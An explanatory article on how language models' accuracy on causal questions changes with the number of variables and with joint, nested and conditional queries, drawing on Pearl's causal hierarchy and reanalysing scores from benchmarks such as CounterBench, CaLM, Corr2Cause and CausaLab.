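# How language models' accuracy on causal questions changes with more variables and nested conditions

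## What a causal question asks and what can make it harder

A causal question asks how one thing affects another, such as whether a drug cured a patient, what a higher price would do to sales, or whether a house would have burned down without the faulty wire. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer such questions, and researchers want to know how reliably. Researchers usually test this by describing a small invented causal system in a paragraph, supposing some change to it, and asking the model what would follow. Because they wrote the system, they know the right answer and can measure how the share of correct replies changes when they enlarge the system or complicate the question.

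The share of causal questions that language models answer correctly often falls as the questions become more complex. How far it falls depends on the model and on the kind of complexity added, because a question can become more complex in several largely unrelated ways. Distinguishing them requires some formal concepts, most of which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### A system of three variables

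A variable is one event or quantity in a causal system. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that determine each variable's value from its direct causes and from factors outside the system.

Take a machine with a switch, a standby light and a motor. The light glows when the machine has power and the switch is off. The motor runs when the machine has power and the switch is on. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model is:

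- Switch = Hand
- Light = Power AND NOT Switch
- Motor = Power AND Switch

Switch, Light and Motor are the variables. Hand (whether somebody has turned the switch on) and Power (whether current reaches the machine) are outside factors, whose values are set outside the model. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and NOT turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

Suppose there is current and nobody has touched the switch, so Power = 1 and Hand = 0. Then Switch = 0 and NOT Switch = 1. Light = 1 AND 1 = 1, so the light is on. Motor = 1 AND 0 = 0, so the motor is off.

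Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, divides any such model into outside factors U, variables V and a set of functions F. Once U has a value, the functions determine the value of every variable in V. If the outside factors vary from case to case, the probabilities of their values determine the probabilities of the values of V.

People often draw a causal model as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, the graph shows which variables depend on which, while the equations also show how. In the machine's graph, for example, the arrows from Switch to Light and from Switch to Motor look the same, though turning the switch on turns the light off and starts the motor. A question that gave only the arrows would usually have no answer.

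### Observing, intervening and looking back

Say the machine has power 80% of the time, the switch is on half the time, and the two are unrelated.

Someone sees the light glowing. The light glows only when the switch is off, so the motor cannot be running. In symbols, P(Motor = 1 | Light = 1) = 0.

Now suppose somebody makes the bulb glow with a spare battery. This is an intervention, which sets a variable to a value by replacing that variable's equation, here with Light = 1, and leaves the other equations unchanged. The glow is no longer evidence about the switch. The motor runs as often as before, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time. This is written P(Motor = 1 | do(Light = 1)) = 0.4, where "do" marks a value that somebody imposed.

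A counterfactual query asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, suppose the switch was off, the light was glowing and the motor was still. Would the motor have run if the switch had been on? Pearl's procedure for answering such a query has three steps.

1. *Abduction* works out the unobserved factors from what was observed, before changing anything. The light was glowing, and it cannot glow without current, so Power = 1.
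2. *Intervention* (Pearl's own word here is "action") replaces Switch = Hand with Switch = 1. Power keeps the value that abduction gave it.
3. *Prediction* solves the altered equations. Motor = 1 AND 1 = 1, so yes, the motor would have run.

If the light had been dark while the switch was off, abduction would have given Power = 0 and the answer would have been no. If nobody had observed anything about the machine, the best answer to "will the motor run if I turn the switch on?" would be "with 80% probability". The same supposition about the same equations therefore has three different answers, depending on the evidence.

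The second step is easy to get wrong. The light glows in the actual case but not in the altered one, because turning the switch on puts the light out. The solver should carry over Power, which the light helped to establish, because carrying over the glowing light instead leads to a contradiction.

Pearl's general version follows the same steps. Y_x(u) is the value Y takes when the outside factors are u and the constant x has replaced X's equation. To find the probability that Y_x = y given evidence e, the method updates the probabilities of the outside factors from P(u) to P(u | e), replaces X's equation with x, and uses the modified model to compute the probability that Y = y.

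### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges these kinds of question in a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest is association, or seeing ("What does a symptom tell me about a disease?"). The next is intervention, or doing ("If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?"). The highest is counterfactuals, or imagining ("Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"). Information from one level does not in general answer questions from a higher one. Sales records show what customers did at past prices, but those prices changed for reasons that may not hold when a manager decides to double them. Even a controlled experiment does not generally answer counterfactual questions, because researchers cannot observe what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug.

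In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved that this gap exists for almost all structural causal models. They also analyze an imaginary drug at all three levels, and it looks helpful at one and harmful at another. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease show. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug is fatal to people without resistance, and the patients who took it did well because most of them were already resistant. Among the untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved about 2%.

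A reversal like this can occur with only three variables. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example with a treatment, recovery and the patient's age, which is unobserved and influences the other two.

The three levels of Pearl's hierarchy rank questions by the information an answer needs, which is different from how difficult the questions are for a language model. A test that states every equation supplies that information, so questions at all three levels become calculations. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the hierarchy is independent of the ones computer scientists use to rank problems by time or memory. A counterfactual question about three variables can easily take less work than an observational question in a system of twenty.

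A question can also be worded as a counterfactual when it only asks about an intervention. If the question about the machine had stated that the power was on, there would have been nothing to infer by abduction, and "would the motor have run?" would have been an intervention question. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many earlier tests had this defect and therefore overestimated how well models reason counterfactually.

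### Six things that can grow

The number of variables is the easiest source of difficulty to count. Each variable adds a sentence to read and an equation to keep in mind, but whether it adds work to the calculation depends on its position in the causal graph. An intervention changes only what lies downstream of it, and only what lies upstream of the outcome can affect the outcome, so a solver who recognizes this can skip the rest.

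The number of **direct causes per variable** can also make a question harder. An equation with one yes/no cause has two cases, and an equation with k such causes has 2^k, or 32 for five causes. A simple rule ("all of them together") can describe those cases in a few words, but a mixture of AND, OR and NOT may need a longer description.

**Path length** is the number of causal links between the cause and the effect asked about. Each link needs the result of the one before, so a model has to work through them in order. Path length depends partly on how someone describes the system. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the knob controls the gas level, the gas level controls the flame, and the flame controls how well the meat cooks. The path from knob to meat has three links and two mediators (variables on the path in between), the gas level and the flame. If the description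 omits both mediators, the same grill has one link. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, measured errors against the complexity of the causal paths to find out how well a model puts the pieces of a longer path together.

The **number of suppositions** is how many changes a question introduces. Adding suppositions doesn't necessarily make a question harder, because each one removes an equation. On a chain from X to M to Y, the supposition "not X" leaves two links to work through. Adding "and suppose M happened anyway" makes X irrelevant to Y, so only the link from M to Y is left.

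**Observed facts** can also make a question easier or harder. A fact can provide a value that the solver would otherwise have had to compute, or it can require reasoning backwards from effect to cause. It can also be useless. For example, knowing that the machine's switch was off doesn't help the solver determine whether the power was on.

The last source of difficulty is the **number of hidden variables**, meaning factors that affect the outcome but whose values are not given in the question. With h yes/no hidden variables, there are 2^h possible combinations of values, and the observed facts may leave several of them possible. For example, if the switch was on and nobody looked at the motor, the light being off is equally consistent with a live machine and a dead one. Vashishtha and colleagues build their test around such cases, using short computer programs with inputs that the model cannot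 see. They score the model's reply against the full set of outputs that are still possible. One group of their programs has three hidden inputs each, but those programs also contain loops, so a low score could be due to either the hidden inputs or the loops.

### Two small graphs

Nothing forces these six quantities to rise together. Compare two systems:

- **First system:** X → M → Y, with side branches X → D, X → E, M → F and Y → G
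- **Second system:** A → B → C → Z, with a hidden variable H → C

In the first example, M happens exactly when X does, and Y happens when M does not. D and E follow X, F follows M, and G follows Y. The question is whether Y would happen if neither X nor D did. The answer is yes, and it takes two steps: without X, M does not happen, and without M, Y does. Four of the seven variables (D, E, F and G) do not affect the answer, so supposing that D does not happen makes no difference.

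In the second, B follows A, and Z follows C. C happens when exactly one of B and H does. A happened and Z did not. Would Z have happened without A? Z did not happen, so C did not either. A happened, so B did too. With B happening, C could only fail to happen if H also happened. Without A, B would not have happened but H still would have, so C and therefore Z would have happened. The answer is again yes, but reaching it takes six steps, three of them to establish that H happened.

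| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Variables, leaving out hidden ones | 7 | 4 |
| Most direct causes of any one variable | 1 | 2, counting H |
| Path length | 2 | 3 |
| Suppositions | 2 | 1 |
| Observed facts | 0 | 2 |
| Hidden variables | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who sorted these questions by number of variables, or by number of suppositions, would put them in the wrong order.

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a collection of yes/no questions in invented words, gives a similar test item with nine variables. Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens if Druk does not, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur if neither Nuv nor Splee did. Splee and Blen have no effects, so they don't matter here. Zimb happens either way, because Druk causes it directly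 and the absence of Druk causes it through Plog and Skrim. Wrox therefore occurs with or without Nuv, and the correct answer is yes.

In one of the wrong answers that Chen and colleagues print, the model mishandles the NOT and concludes from the absence of Druk that Plog is also absent. One example doesn't show how common this mistake is. But in a plot of accuracy against the number of variables, the answer would appear as a failure at nine variables, even though the mistake concerned one link between two of them.

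### Prompts, models and guessing

Results also depend on how the researcher asks the question. Standard prompting gives the model no instructions on how to reason. A prompt can also request a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. CausalCoT, an elaborate version, guides the model through extracting the graph, formalising the query and computing the answer. A reasoning model does not need such a request, because its developers trained it to write long reasoning before it answers. For example, Vashishtha and colleagues list OpenAI's o4-mini as a reasoning model and its GPT-4o as a general one.

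Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing. Half of the CounterBench answers are yes and half are no, so random guessing and always answering yes would both score about 50%, and a model with that score could be doing either. Small differences near 50% also mean little, because random guessing on 250 such questions scores between about 44% and 56% about 95% of the time.

When questions have two possible answers, a score above chance overstates the share a model can solve, because the model also gets some right by guessing. If it solves a share k of the questions and guesses at the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 75% would mean that it solved half of them. Guessing rarely succeeds when a model has to produce the answer itself, as with the program outputs of Vashishtha and colleagues, so a score of 50% there is evidence of real ability.

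## Accuracy as the number of variables grows

CounterBench, the test with the question about Nuv and Wrox, has questions with five to nine variables. Chen and colleagues published a first version in February 2025 with 1,000 questions, 200 for each number of variables. A version with 1,200 questions appeared in 2026 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

### What CounterBench asks

In each question, the model must imagine a world with no factors beyond the stated conditions. The question lists what causes what and asks whether the last event would happen if an earlier one had not. The events have nonsense names, such as Ziklo and Kelp, so that the model can't rely on what it has read about real causal links like that between smoking and cancer. The rules are deterministic, meaning that the causes fully determine the effect, so each question has one right answer.

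Yes and no answers are evenly split at every question size, so chance level stays at 50%. If larger questions had "no" as the answer more often, a model biased toward answering "no" would seem to improve as the questions grew.

Two PhD students with expertise in causal inference each answered 200 randomly chosen questions and averaged 97.75%, or nine mistakes in 400 answers. They took four hours, a little over a minute per question. They had seen practice examples and written guidelines and discussed how to apply them, so the score describes trained experts, not people in general. Chen and colleagues give a single average for all numbers of variables, and nine mistakes would be too few to tell whether people also do worse with nine variables than with five.

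### One model's scores by size

The first version of the paper breaks the scores down by size for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Chen and colleagues tested it with standard prompting, CausalCoT, and their own prompt, CoIn, which makes the model compute the variables one by one and then check them.

| Variables | Standard prompting | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 67.0% | 92.0% |
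| 6 | 50.0% | 61.0% | 82.0% |
| 7 | 50.0% | 63.5% | 82.0% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 61.5% | 73.5% |
| 9 | 50.0% | 55.5% | 73.5% |

With standard prompting, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question, so that column doesn't show how the number of variables affects accuracy. Accuracy falls by 11.5 and 18.5 points in the other two columns.

Testing only n questions introduces chance error into a score p. The typical size of that error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.3 points for a score of 67% and 3.5 points for a score of 55.5%. The standard error of the difference is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or 4.8 points, so the drop under CausalCoT is about 2.4 standard errors. If size made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about once in 60 tries. The drop under CoIn is about 5 standard errors, which would turn up less than once in a million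 tries.

This calculation treats the 200 questions as independent, which probably understates the standard errors. Chen and colleagues generated the questions from templates, and if several share a graph, a model that misinterprets the graph may get them all wrong. If the 200 questions were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the CoIn drop would still be convincing at 3.6 standard errors, but the CausalCoT drop would shrink to 1.7 and no longer be convincing.

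The middle rows support much less. Under CausalCoT, accuracy rises by 2.5 points from six variables to seven, but that is half a standard error and gives no reason to think that seven variables are easier than six. The table shows a decline under CoIn without showing whether accuracy falls gradually or drops suddenly past a certain number of variables. The scores fall mostly in two steps, after five variables and after seven, but a straight line that falls by about 4.6 points per variable also fits all five well, with none more than about 1.2 standard errors from it. At around 62% accuracy, a five-point difference between neighbouring sizes would reach two standard errors only with about 750 questions per size.

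Correcting for guessing with the formula given earlier makes the decline look steeper. By that measure, GPT-4o mini with CoIn solved 84% of the five-variable questions and 47% of the nine-variable ones. With CausalCoT, it solved 34% and 11%. The 11% figure is barely distinguishable from zero, because the uncorrected accuracy of 55.5% is only 1.6 standard errors above chance.

The drop in accuracy may come from more variables, longer paths, or both, and scores sorted only by number of variables don't show which. In the sample question that Chen and colleagues print for their simplest type, the seven variables form a single chain with six links. Adding a variable to such a chain also adds a link to the path.

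Chen and colleagues dropped this table from the AAAI version. They still write that accuracy decreases with the number of "variants" (meaning variables) under CausalCoT and CoIn, and they promise details in the next section, but that section covers a different dataset. The old numbers still seem to apply, because their averages over the five sizes, 61.7% for CausalCoT and 80.6% for CoIn, exactly match the averages of the AAAI version's scores on the four original question types. The 200 questions added later are a fifth type, backdoor queries, in which a common cause influences both the changed variable and the outcome.

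The paper also doesn't report how larger models' accuracy changes with the number of variables. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) averaged 91.8% with CoIn, but that average could reflect a fall from 100% at five variables to 82% at nine, or no fall at all.

### A curve that turned upwards

In a second test, CaLM, accuracy fell and then rose as the number of variables grew. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested 28 models released between 2020 and 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but how this pattern arose is still instructive.

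In one part of CaLM, models are given a causal graph of three to nine variables and some probabilities, and have to calculate a number, such as how much a treatment changes the probability of an outcome. Chen, Peng and colleagues took the five best models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and averaged each one's scores over five kinds of calculation and nine prompts. All five models scored lower as the graphs grew from three variables to five, but their scores generally rose from six variables to nine.

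The authors attribute the improvement to how they built the dataset. Some of the 28 models could read only 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A larger graph takes more words to describe, which leaves less room for the probabilities. To stay within the limit, the authors included more questions about larger graphs in which the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Those questions need few probabilities, and the answer is always zero.

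The other questions take more work. If the treatment X affects the outcome Y and nothing influences both, the average effect is a subtraction:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)

If a common cause Z influences both, the solver has to do the subtraction separately for each value of Z and weight the results by how common each value is:

Σ_z P(Z = z) × [P(Y = 1 | X = 1, Z = z) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0, Z = z)]

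If Z is a yes/no variable, this calculation takes four conditional probabilities and two weights. GPT-4 correctly answered more than 30% of the questions without a common cause, but all five models scored close to zero on the questions with one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60% of no-effect questions and 20% of other questions correctly, whatever the size of the graph. If no-effect questions make up a fifth of the questions about small graphs and four fifths of those about large graphs, the model's overall accuracy rises from 28% on small graphs to 52% on large ones, only because the mix of questions is different.

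Chen, Peng and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends mostly on the difficulty of the calculation and only marginally on the number of variables. The large gap in accuracy between calculations is good evidence for the first claim, but the curve doesn't justify the second. If the changing mix of calculations could produce the rise in accuracy, it could also have hidden a real decline at the larger sizes. Testing this would require comparing graphs of different sizes on the same kind of calculation.

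### When the model has to find the graph

CounterBench and CaLM both give the model the causal relationships. In causal discovery, the model has to infer the causal graph from observations or statements about correlations, so extra variables make the task harder in a different way.

Working forward through a given causal graph takes at most one computation per variable, so nine variables need at most nine computations. If the graph is unknown, however, a new variable could be connected to any of the existing ones, in either direction.

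Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 graphs. Two of them run in a circle (A → B → C → A and its reverse). Removing these leaves 25 directed acyclic graphs, which are graphs in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. The same count gives 543 for four variables, 29,281 for five and 3,781,503 for six.

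A sensible solver can use a standard method such as the PC algorithm instead of trying every graph. The algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes a connection whenever the two are independent, either outright or once some other variables are known. It then works out the directions of the remaining connections where the remaining pattern allows. This takes much less computation than listing graphs, though the work can still grow quickly. Checking every pair against every possible set of the other variables would take 6 checks for three variables and 240 for six.

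*Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) adds that larger graphs fill the prompt with more descriptions and relationships, and argues that this makes language models more likely to rely on surface heuristics instead of reasoning. This is a plausible second reason for accuracy to fall as graphs grow, and it would apply even to a solver with an efficient method.

#### Corr2Cause

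Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a text-based test of causal discovery, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each problem lists all the correlations and independences among two to six variables, and the model has to judge whether a claim such as "A directly causes B" follows from these relationships.

Suppose three variables, A, B and C, have no hidden causes. If A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A is independent of C, only one graph fits, A → B ← C, so the claim that A directly causes B is valid. If instead all three correlate, but A tells you nothing more about C once you know B, three graphs fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. A causes B in only the first, so the claim doesn't follow.

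Size changes several features of these questions at once, as the dataset's own statistics show:

| Variables | Questions in the test set | Average length of the text, in tokens | Valid claims in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 32 | 0% |
| 3 | 48 | 52 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 72 | 104 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 514 | 213 | 13.0% |
| 6 | 522 | 435 | 18.9% |

The average number of graphs that fit a description also rises, from 1.0 with two variables to 2.7 with six.

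Jin and colleagues tested 17 existing models, and none did well. Their main metric was F1, which combines precision P (the share of claims the model calls valid that are valid) and recall R (the share of valid claims it finds) as 2PR/(P + R). The April 2023 version of GPT-4 had an F1 of 29.1%, compared with 20.4% for random guessing. A version of BART, a smaller and older model, had the highest F1 of the 17, at 33.4%. GPT-4's accuracy was 64.6%, well below the 84.8% achievable by calling every claim invalid.

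The models did badly overall, but these scores combine graphs of all sizes, and 89% of the test questions involve the largest, which have five or six variables. The scores therefore don't show whether the models would have done well on graphs with three variables.

Splitting the scores by size would be less informative than it sounds, because the share of valid claims rises with the number of variables, as the last column of the table shows. A program that calls every claim invalid, without reading the question, would be about 97% accurate at three variables and 81% at six. F1 shifts in the opposite direction, and tossing a coin for each claim would give an F1 of about 6% at three variables and 27% at six. Comparing sizes fairly on this dataset would require balancing the valid and invalid claims first, as CounterBench does with its yes and no answers.

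Jin and colleagues also trained models on the task. RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from 2019, reached an F1 of 94.7% after training on about 206,000 examples, 96% of which had six variables. The number of possible graphs evidently didn't prevent the model from answering six-variable questions correctly. But its F1 dropped to 55.5% when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims, and to 67.9% when they renamed A, B and C as Z, Y and X. The model had apparently learned a good deal about the phrasing and the letters, in addition to anything it learned about causation.

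*Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) infers from the untrained models' poor scores that making language models larger is not enough to solve the task. That may have been a fair conclusion about 2023 models, but the scores are weak evidence about later models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

### Newer models in a simulated laboratory

More recently, *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a simulated laboratory where crystals have properties such as temperature, radiation and conductivity, along with a resonance frequency. Hidden equations connect these properties, such as frequency = 10 + 2 × temperature + 3 × radiation. The model receives two earlier measurement records, then runs experiments on one crystal by changing a property and reading off the results. It then has to predict the exact frequency of a second crystal that obeys the same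 equations, and identify which properties cause which.

An experiment here changes the constant term in a property's equation but, unlike the interventions defined earlier, leaves the influence of that property's causes in place.

The systems have three to seven variables, and larger systems allow more experiments, with 12 for four variables and 20 for six. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, still predicted the frequency correctly in only 48% of the four-variable systems and 24% of the six-variable ones. Yang and colleagues used up to 50 systems of each size and ran each once, so the drop is about 2.6 standard errors. The scores need no correction for guessing because the answer is an exact number.

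GPT-5.2-high, a stronger OpenAI model set to reason at length, had the best predictions at every size, but its accuracy fell too, to 64% at seven variables. At that size, it got an average of 4.8 arrows wrong (missing, extra or reversed) in systems with 21 pairs of variables. It scored 80% in a separate set of runs with six variables. With 50 systems in each set, the difference between the two scores is about 1.8 standard errors, which is too small to conclude that the model's ability drops abruptly between six and seven variables.

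One possible reason for the decline is that models choose poor experiments. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the results of a prepared series of experiments that leaves few graphs possible. Its accuracy rose a great deal, to 90% with four variables and 44% with six. But accuracy still fell by about half from four variables to six, as it had when the model chose its own experiments, so using the evidence must also get harder as the number of variables grows.

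A model can predict the frequency well without finding the full graph. With six variables and only measurement records, GPT-5.2-high predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly, but its F1 for the arrows was just 0.47. When it could also run experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 rose to 0.80. The second crystal's other properties are visible, so a model that has worked out the equation for the frequency can calculate it without knowing how temperature and radiation affect each other. A study that reported only predictions would therefore make larger systems look easier for models to understand than they are.

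The number of variables may matter less than how many of them directly affect the frequency. Yang and colleagues changed some systems so that the frequency could also affect other properties, while keeping the average number of arrows the same. The frequency then had fewer direct causes, and predictions improved in systems with four variables and with six, although the models recovered less of the graph.

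In another comparison, Yang and colleagues kept the same 50 four-variable graphs but added squared terms to the equations, so that a property might depend on temperature squared as well as on temperature. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 24%, the same drop as when the number of variables rose from four to six. It still found plausible causes for the frequency but often got the numbers in the equation wrong.

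## Joint, nested and conditional questions

CounterBench's questions differ in their number of variables, their suppositions and the facts stated as observed. Comparing the question types could therefore show whether adding a second supposition or an observed fact makes a question harder for language models. The comparison needs care because Chen and colleagues use "nested" for something simpler than its meaning in causal theory.

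### The five types in CounterBench

As before, u stands for the outside factors. Chen and colleagues illustrate the first four types with a lawn irrigation system that runs only when the weather is sunny and the soil is dry.

- A basic query, Y_x(u), asks what Y would be if X had the value x. Would the system run if the weather were cloudy?
- A joint query, Y_{x,z}(u), supposes several variables changed at once. Would the system run if the weather were cloudy and the soil moist?
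- A nested query, Y_{Z_x}(u), makes one supposition inside another. If the weather had been cloudy, and in that case the soil had been moist, would the system run?
- A conditional query, Y_x(u) given an observed value z of Z, adds a fact to the supposition. The weather is sunny. Would the system run if the soil were moist?
- A backdoor query is also a question about Y_x(u), but a common cause influences both X and Y. Would a marketing campaign raise sales, when the season affects both sales and the decision to launch a campaign?

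### Two meanings of "nested"

A nested CounterBench question lists the causal rules, adds "Assume not X, and based on this assumption, further suppose not V4," and asks whether Y would occur. Read literally, this describes two interventions in a row. Barbero and Sandu (2019), in *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams*, proved that in a system without causal loops, setting one variable and then a different one, in either order, gives the same result as setting both at once. Each intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others alone, so the final equations are the same either way. The nested question is therefore a joint query in different words. The joint and nested irrigation examples even suppose the same conditions, cloudy weather and moist soil.

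In causal theory, Y_{Z_x}(u) is instead the value of Y after an intervention that sets Z to the value it would have had if X had been x (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021, *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*). X itself keeps its actual value. For the lawn, the question would be whether the system would run in today's sunshine if the soil were as moist as it would have been on a cloudy day.

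The two meanings can give opposite answers, as in the example of a lamp with two switches. Let X be the first switch, Z the second and Y the lamp, with 1 meaning up or lit. The lamp lights when exactly one switch is up (Y = X XOR Z), and a mechanism moves the second switch along with the first (Z = X). The first switch is actually up.

| Question | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
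| Suppose X = 0, then suppose Z = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set Z to the value it would have had under X = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the solver first works out that the second switch would have been down if the first had been down. It then goes back to the actual case, where the first switch is up, and puts only the second switch down. Exactly one switch is now up, so the lamp lights.

Researchers mostly use formal nested counterfactuals to separate the routes by which a cause acts. In an example from Correa and colleagues, exercise affects heart disease partly through cholesterol, and the question is how much exercise helps in other ways. The natural direct effect measures this by comparing people who don't exercise with the same people if they exercised but kept the cholesterol they would have had without exercise. A controlled direct effect, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis*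 (2018) explains, instead fixes cholesterol at one chosen level for everybody. It therefore compares two joint queries and, unlike the natural direct effect, involves no formally nested question.

Correa and colleagues also proved that any nested counterfactual can be rewritten without nesting. For exercise X, cholesterol M and disease Y, their theorem gives

P(Y_{x′,M_x} = y) = Σ_m P(Y_{x′,m} = y, M_x = m)

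The proof groups people by the value m that their cholesterol would take under x. Within each group, setting cholesterol to M_x is the same as setting it to m. Each term still combines two suppositions about the same person: how the disease would turn out under x′ and m, and what their cholesterol would be under x.

If exercise, cholesterol and disease have no common causes outside the model, the two parts of each term are independent and the solver can multiply their probabilities. Take these invented figures:

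| | High cholesterol | Disease if cholesterol is high | Disease if cholesterol is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without exercise | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| With exercise | 20% | 30% | 10% |

Without exercise, the risk of disease is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%. With exercise but the cholesterol of people who don't exercise, it is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. The natural direct effect is therefore a drop of 10 points. Exercise also improves cholesterol, which brings the risk down to 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%, so the full effect is a drop of 16 points.

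A solver can also evaluate the nested form directly, as *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) does with neural networks in place of the equations. For the lamp, the solver goes through the equations once with X = 0 to find Z, then again with X set back to 1 and Z held at that value. A nested question from CounterBench needs only one pass.

A nested question sometimes has the same answer as a simpler one. If X affects Y only through Z, setting Z to the value it would have had under x has the same effect on Y as setting X to x. CLadder, a 2023 collection of about 10,000 yes/no causal questions, has an item in which "jyka" affects "yupt", "yupt" affects "kwox", and the probability of kwox is 3% with or without jyka. It asks whether jyka makes kwox more likely through yupt. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, call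 this unanswerable because it gives no probabilities for yupt. But CLadder's answer of "no" is correct, because yupt is the only route and the question rules out unmentioned factors, so the effect through yupt equals the total effect, which is zero.

### Accuracy by type

These are the CausalCoT and CoIn scores of two of the strongest models that Chen and colleagues tested, both from 2024:

| Prompt and model | Basic | Conditional | Joint | Nested | Backdoor |
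|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalCoT, GPT-4o | 80.4% | 72.4% | 80.8% | 81.6% | 60.5% |
| CausalCoT, DeepSeek-V3 | 80.8% | 70.4% | 76.4% | 77.6% | 63.5% |
| CoIn, GPT-4o | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 76.5% |
| CoIn, DeepSeek-V3 | 99.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 94.0% | 83.0% |

Under CausalCoT, nesting made no clear difference. GPT-4o scored 1.2 points higher on nested questions than on basic ones and DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.2 points lower, and both gaps are smaller than one standard error. Both models scored lower on conditional questions than on basic ones, GPT-4o by 8.0 points (2.1 standard errors) and DeepSeek-V3 by 10.4 points (2.7 standard errors). The gaps between basic and backdoor questions were larger, at 19.9 points for GPT-4o and 17.3 points for DeepSeek-V3, both more than four standard errors. After a correction for guessing, GPT-4o's scores imply that it solved about 61% of the basic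 questions and 21% of the backdoor ones.

Weaker models don't follow the same order. Under CausalCoT, GPT-4o mini scored higher on conditional questions (66.4%) than on basic ones (57.2%), and Claude 3 Sonnet scored highest on backdoor questions (65.5%).

With CoIn, GPT-4o answered all 250 basic questions correctly but missed 29 of the 250 nested ones, a gap of nearly six standard errors. It also missed 25 joint questions, and the difference between 25 and 29 could easily be due to chance, as one would expect if joint and nested questions are really the same type. Chen and colleagues report similar results for the other models. Among the eight that scored above chance with CoIn, nested accuracy was between 1.6 points below joint accuracy and 4.0 points above it.

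Switching GPT-4o from CausalCoT to CoIn added 19.6 points on basic questions but only 6.8 on nested ones. CoIn's larger benefit on basic questions may come partly from the worked examples in the prompt, which Chen and colleagues describe as basic.

Dai and colleagues ran CounterBench on newer open models, including Qwen3-32B, which scored 69.9%. They report only overall scores, so it is unclear whether the accuracy differences between question types persist in newer models.

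### Why a second supposition need not hurt

The template that Chen and colleagues give for nested questions is a causal chain from X through V1, V2, V3, V4 and V5 to Y. V3 also requires V1, and V5 also requires V2. The solver must suppose first "not X" and then "not V4". Without V4 there is no V5, and without V5 there is no Y, so the solver can answer from "not V4" and ignore everything upstream of it.

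Their basic template is a single chain from X to Y, in which the solver has to follow the absence of X through six links. A model that identifies which supposition is closest to the outcome could therefore answer the nested question more easily than the basic one, even though the nested question adds a supposition and two of its rules combine two causes.

The nested template also doesn't test whether a model can combine two suppositions. Either "not X" or "not V4" alone would prevent Y, so a model that overlooked one half of the question would still correctly answer no. The same is true of the joint template, which supposes "not X" and "not V3". Questions whose answer is yes need a different structure, such as rules with NOT or OR, which can make a second supposition matter.

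For example, let X cause V1, let V2 occur if V1 does not, and let V2 cause V3, which causes Y. Without X, V1 does not occur, so V2, V3 and Y all do. If the question then supposes "not V3", Y does not occur. A model that works forward from X has to keep the supposed value of V3, because recomputing it from V2 would make V3 occur and give the wrong answer. With an OR rule, a model may have to follow both suppositions. If either A or B is enough for Y, a model that has ruled out A must still work out B to determine Y. The printed templates are too few to show how often each situation arises.

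### What an observed fact adds

In the conditional template, X and V1 are both needed to cause V2, and a chain leads from V2 to Y. In the question, V1 occurred, and the model must say whether Y would occur without X. V2 cannot occur without X, so the information about V1 does not affect the answer.

Other conditional questions require the solver to reason backwards. Dai and colleagues reprint one in which Blaf causes Ziklo, either Ziklo or Blaf causes Trune, Trune causes Vork, and Vork causes Lumbo. Blaf has a 20% chance of occurring. Given that somebody observed Trune, the solver must decide whether Lumbo would occur without Ziklo.

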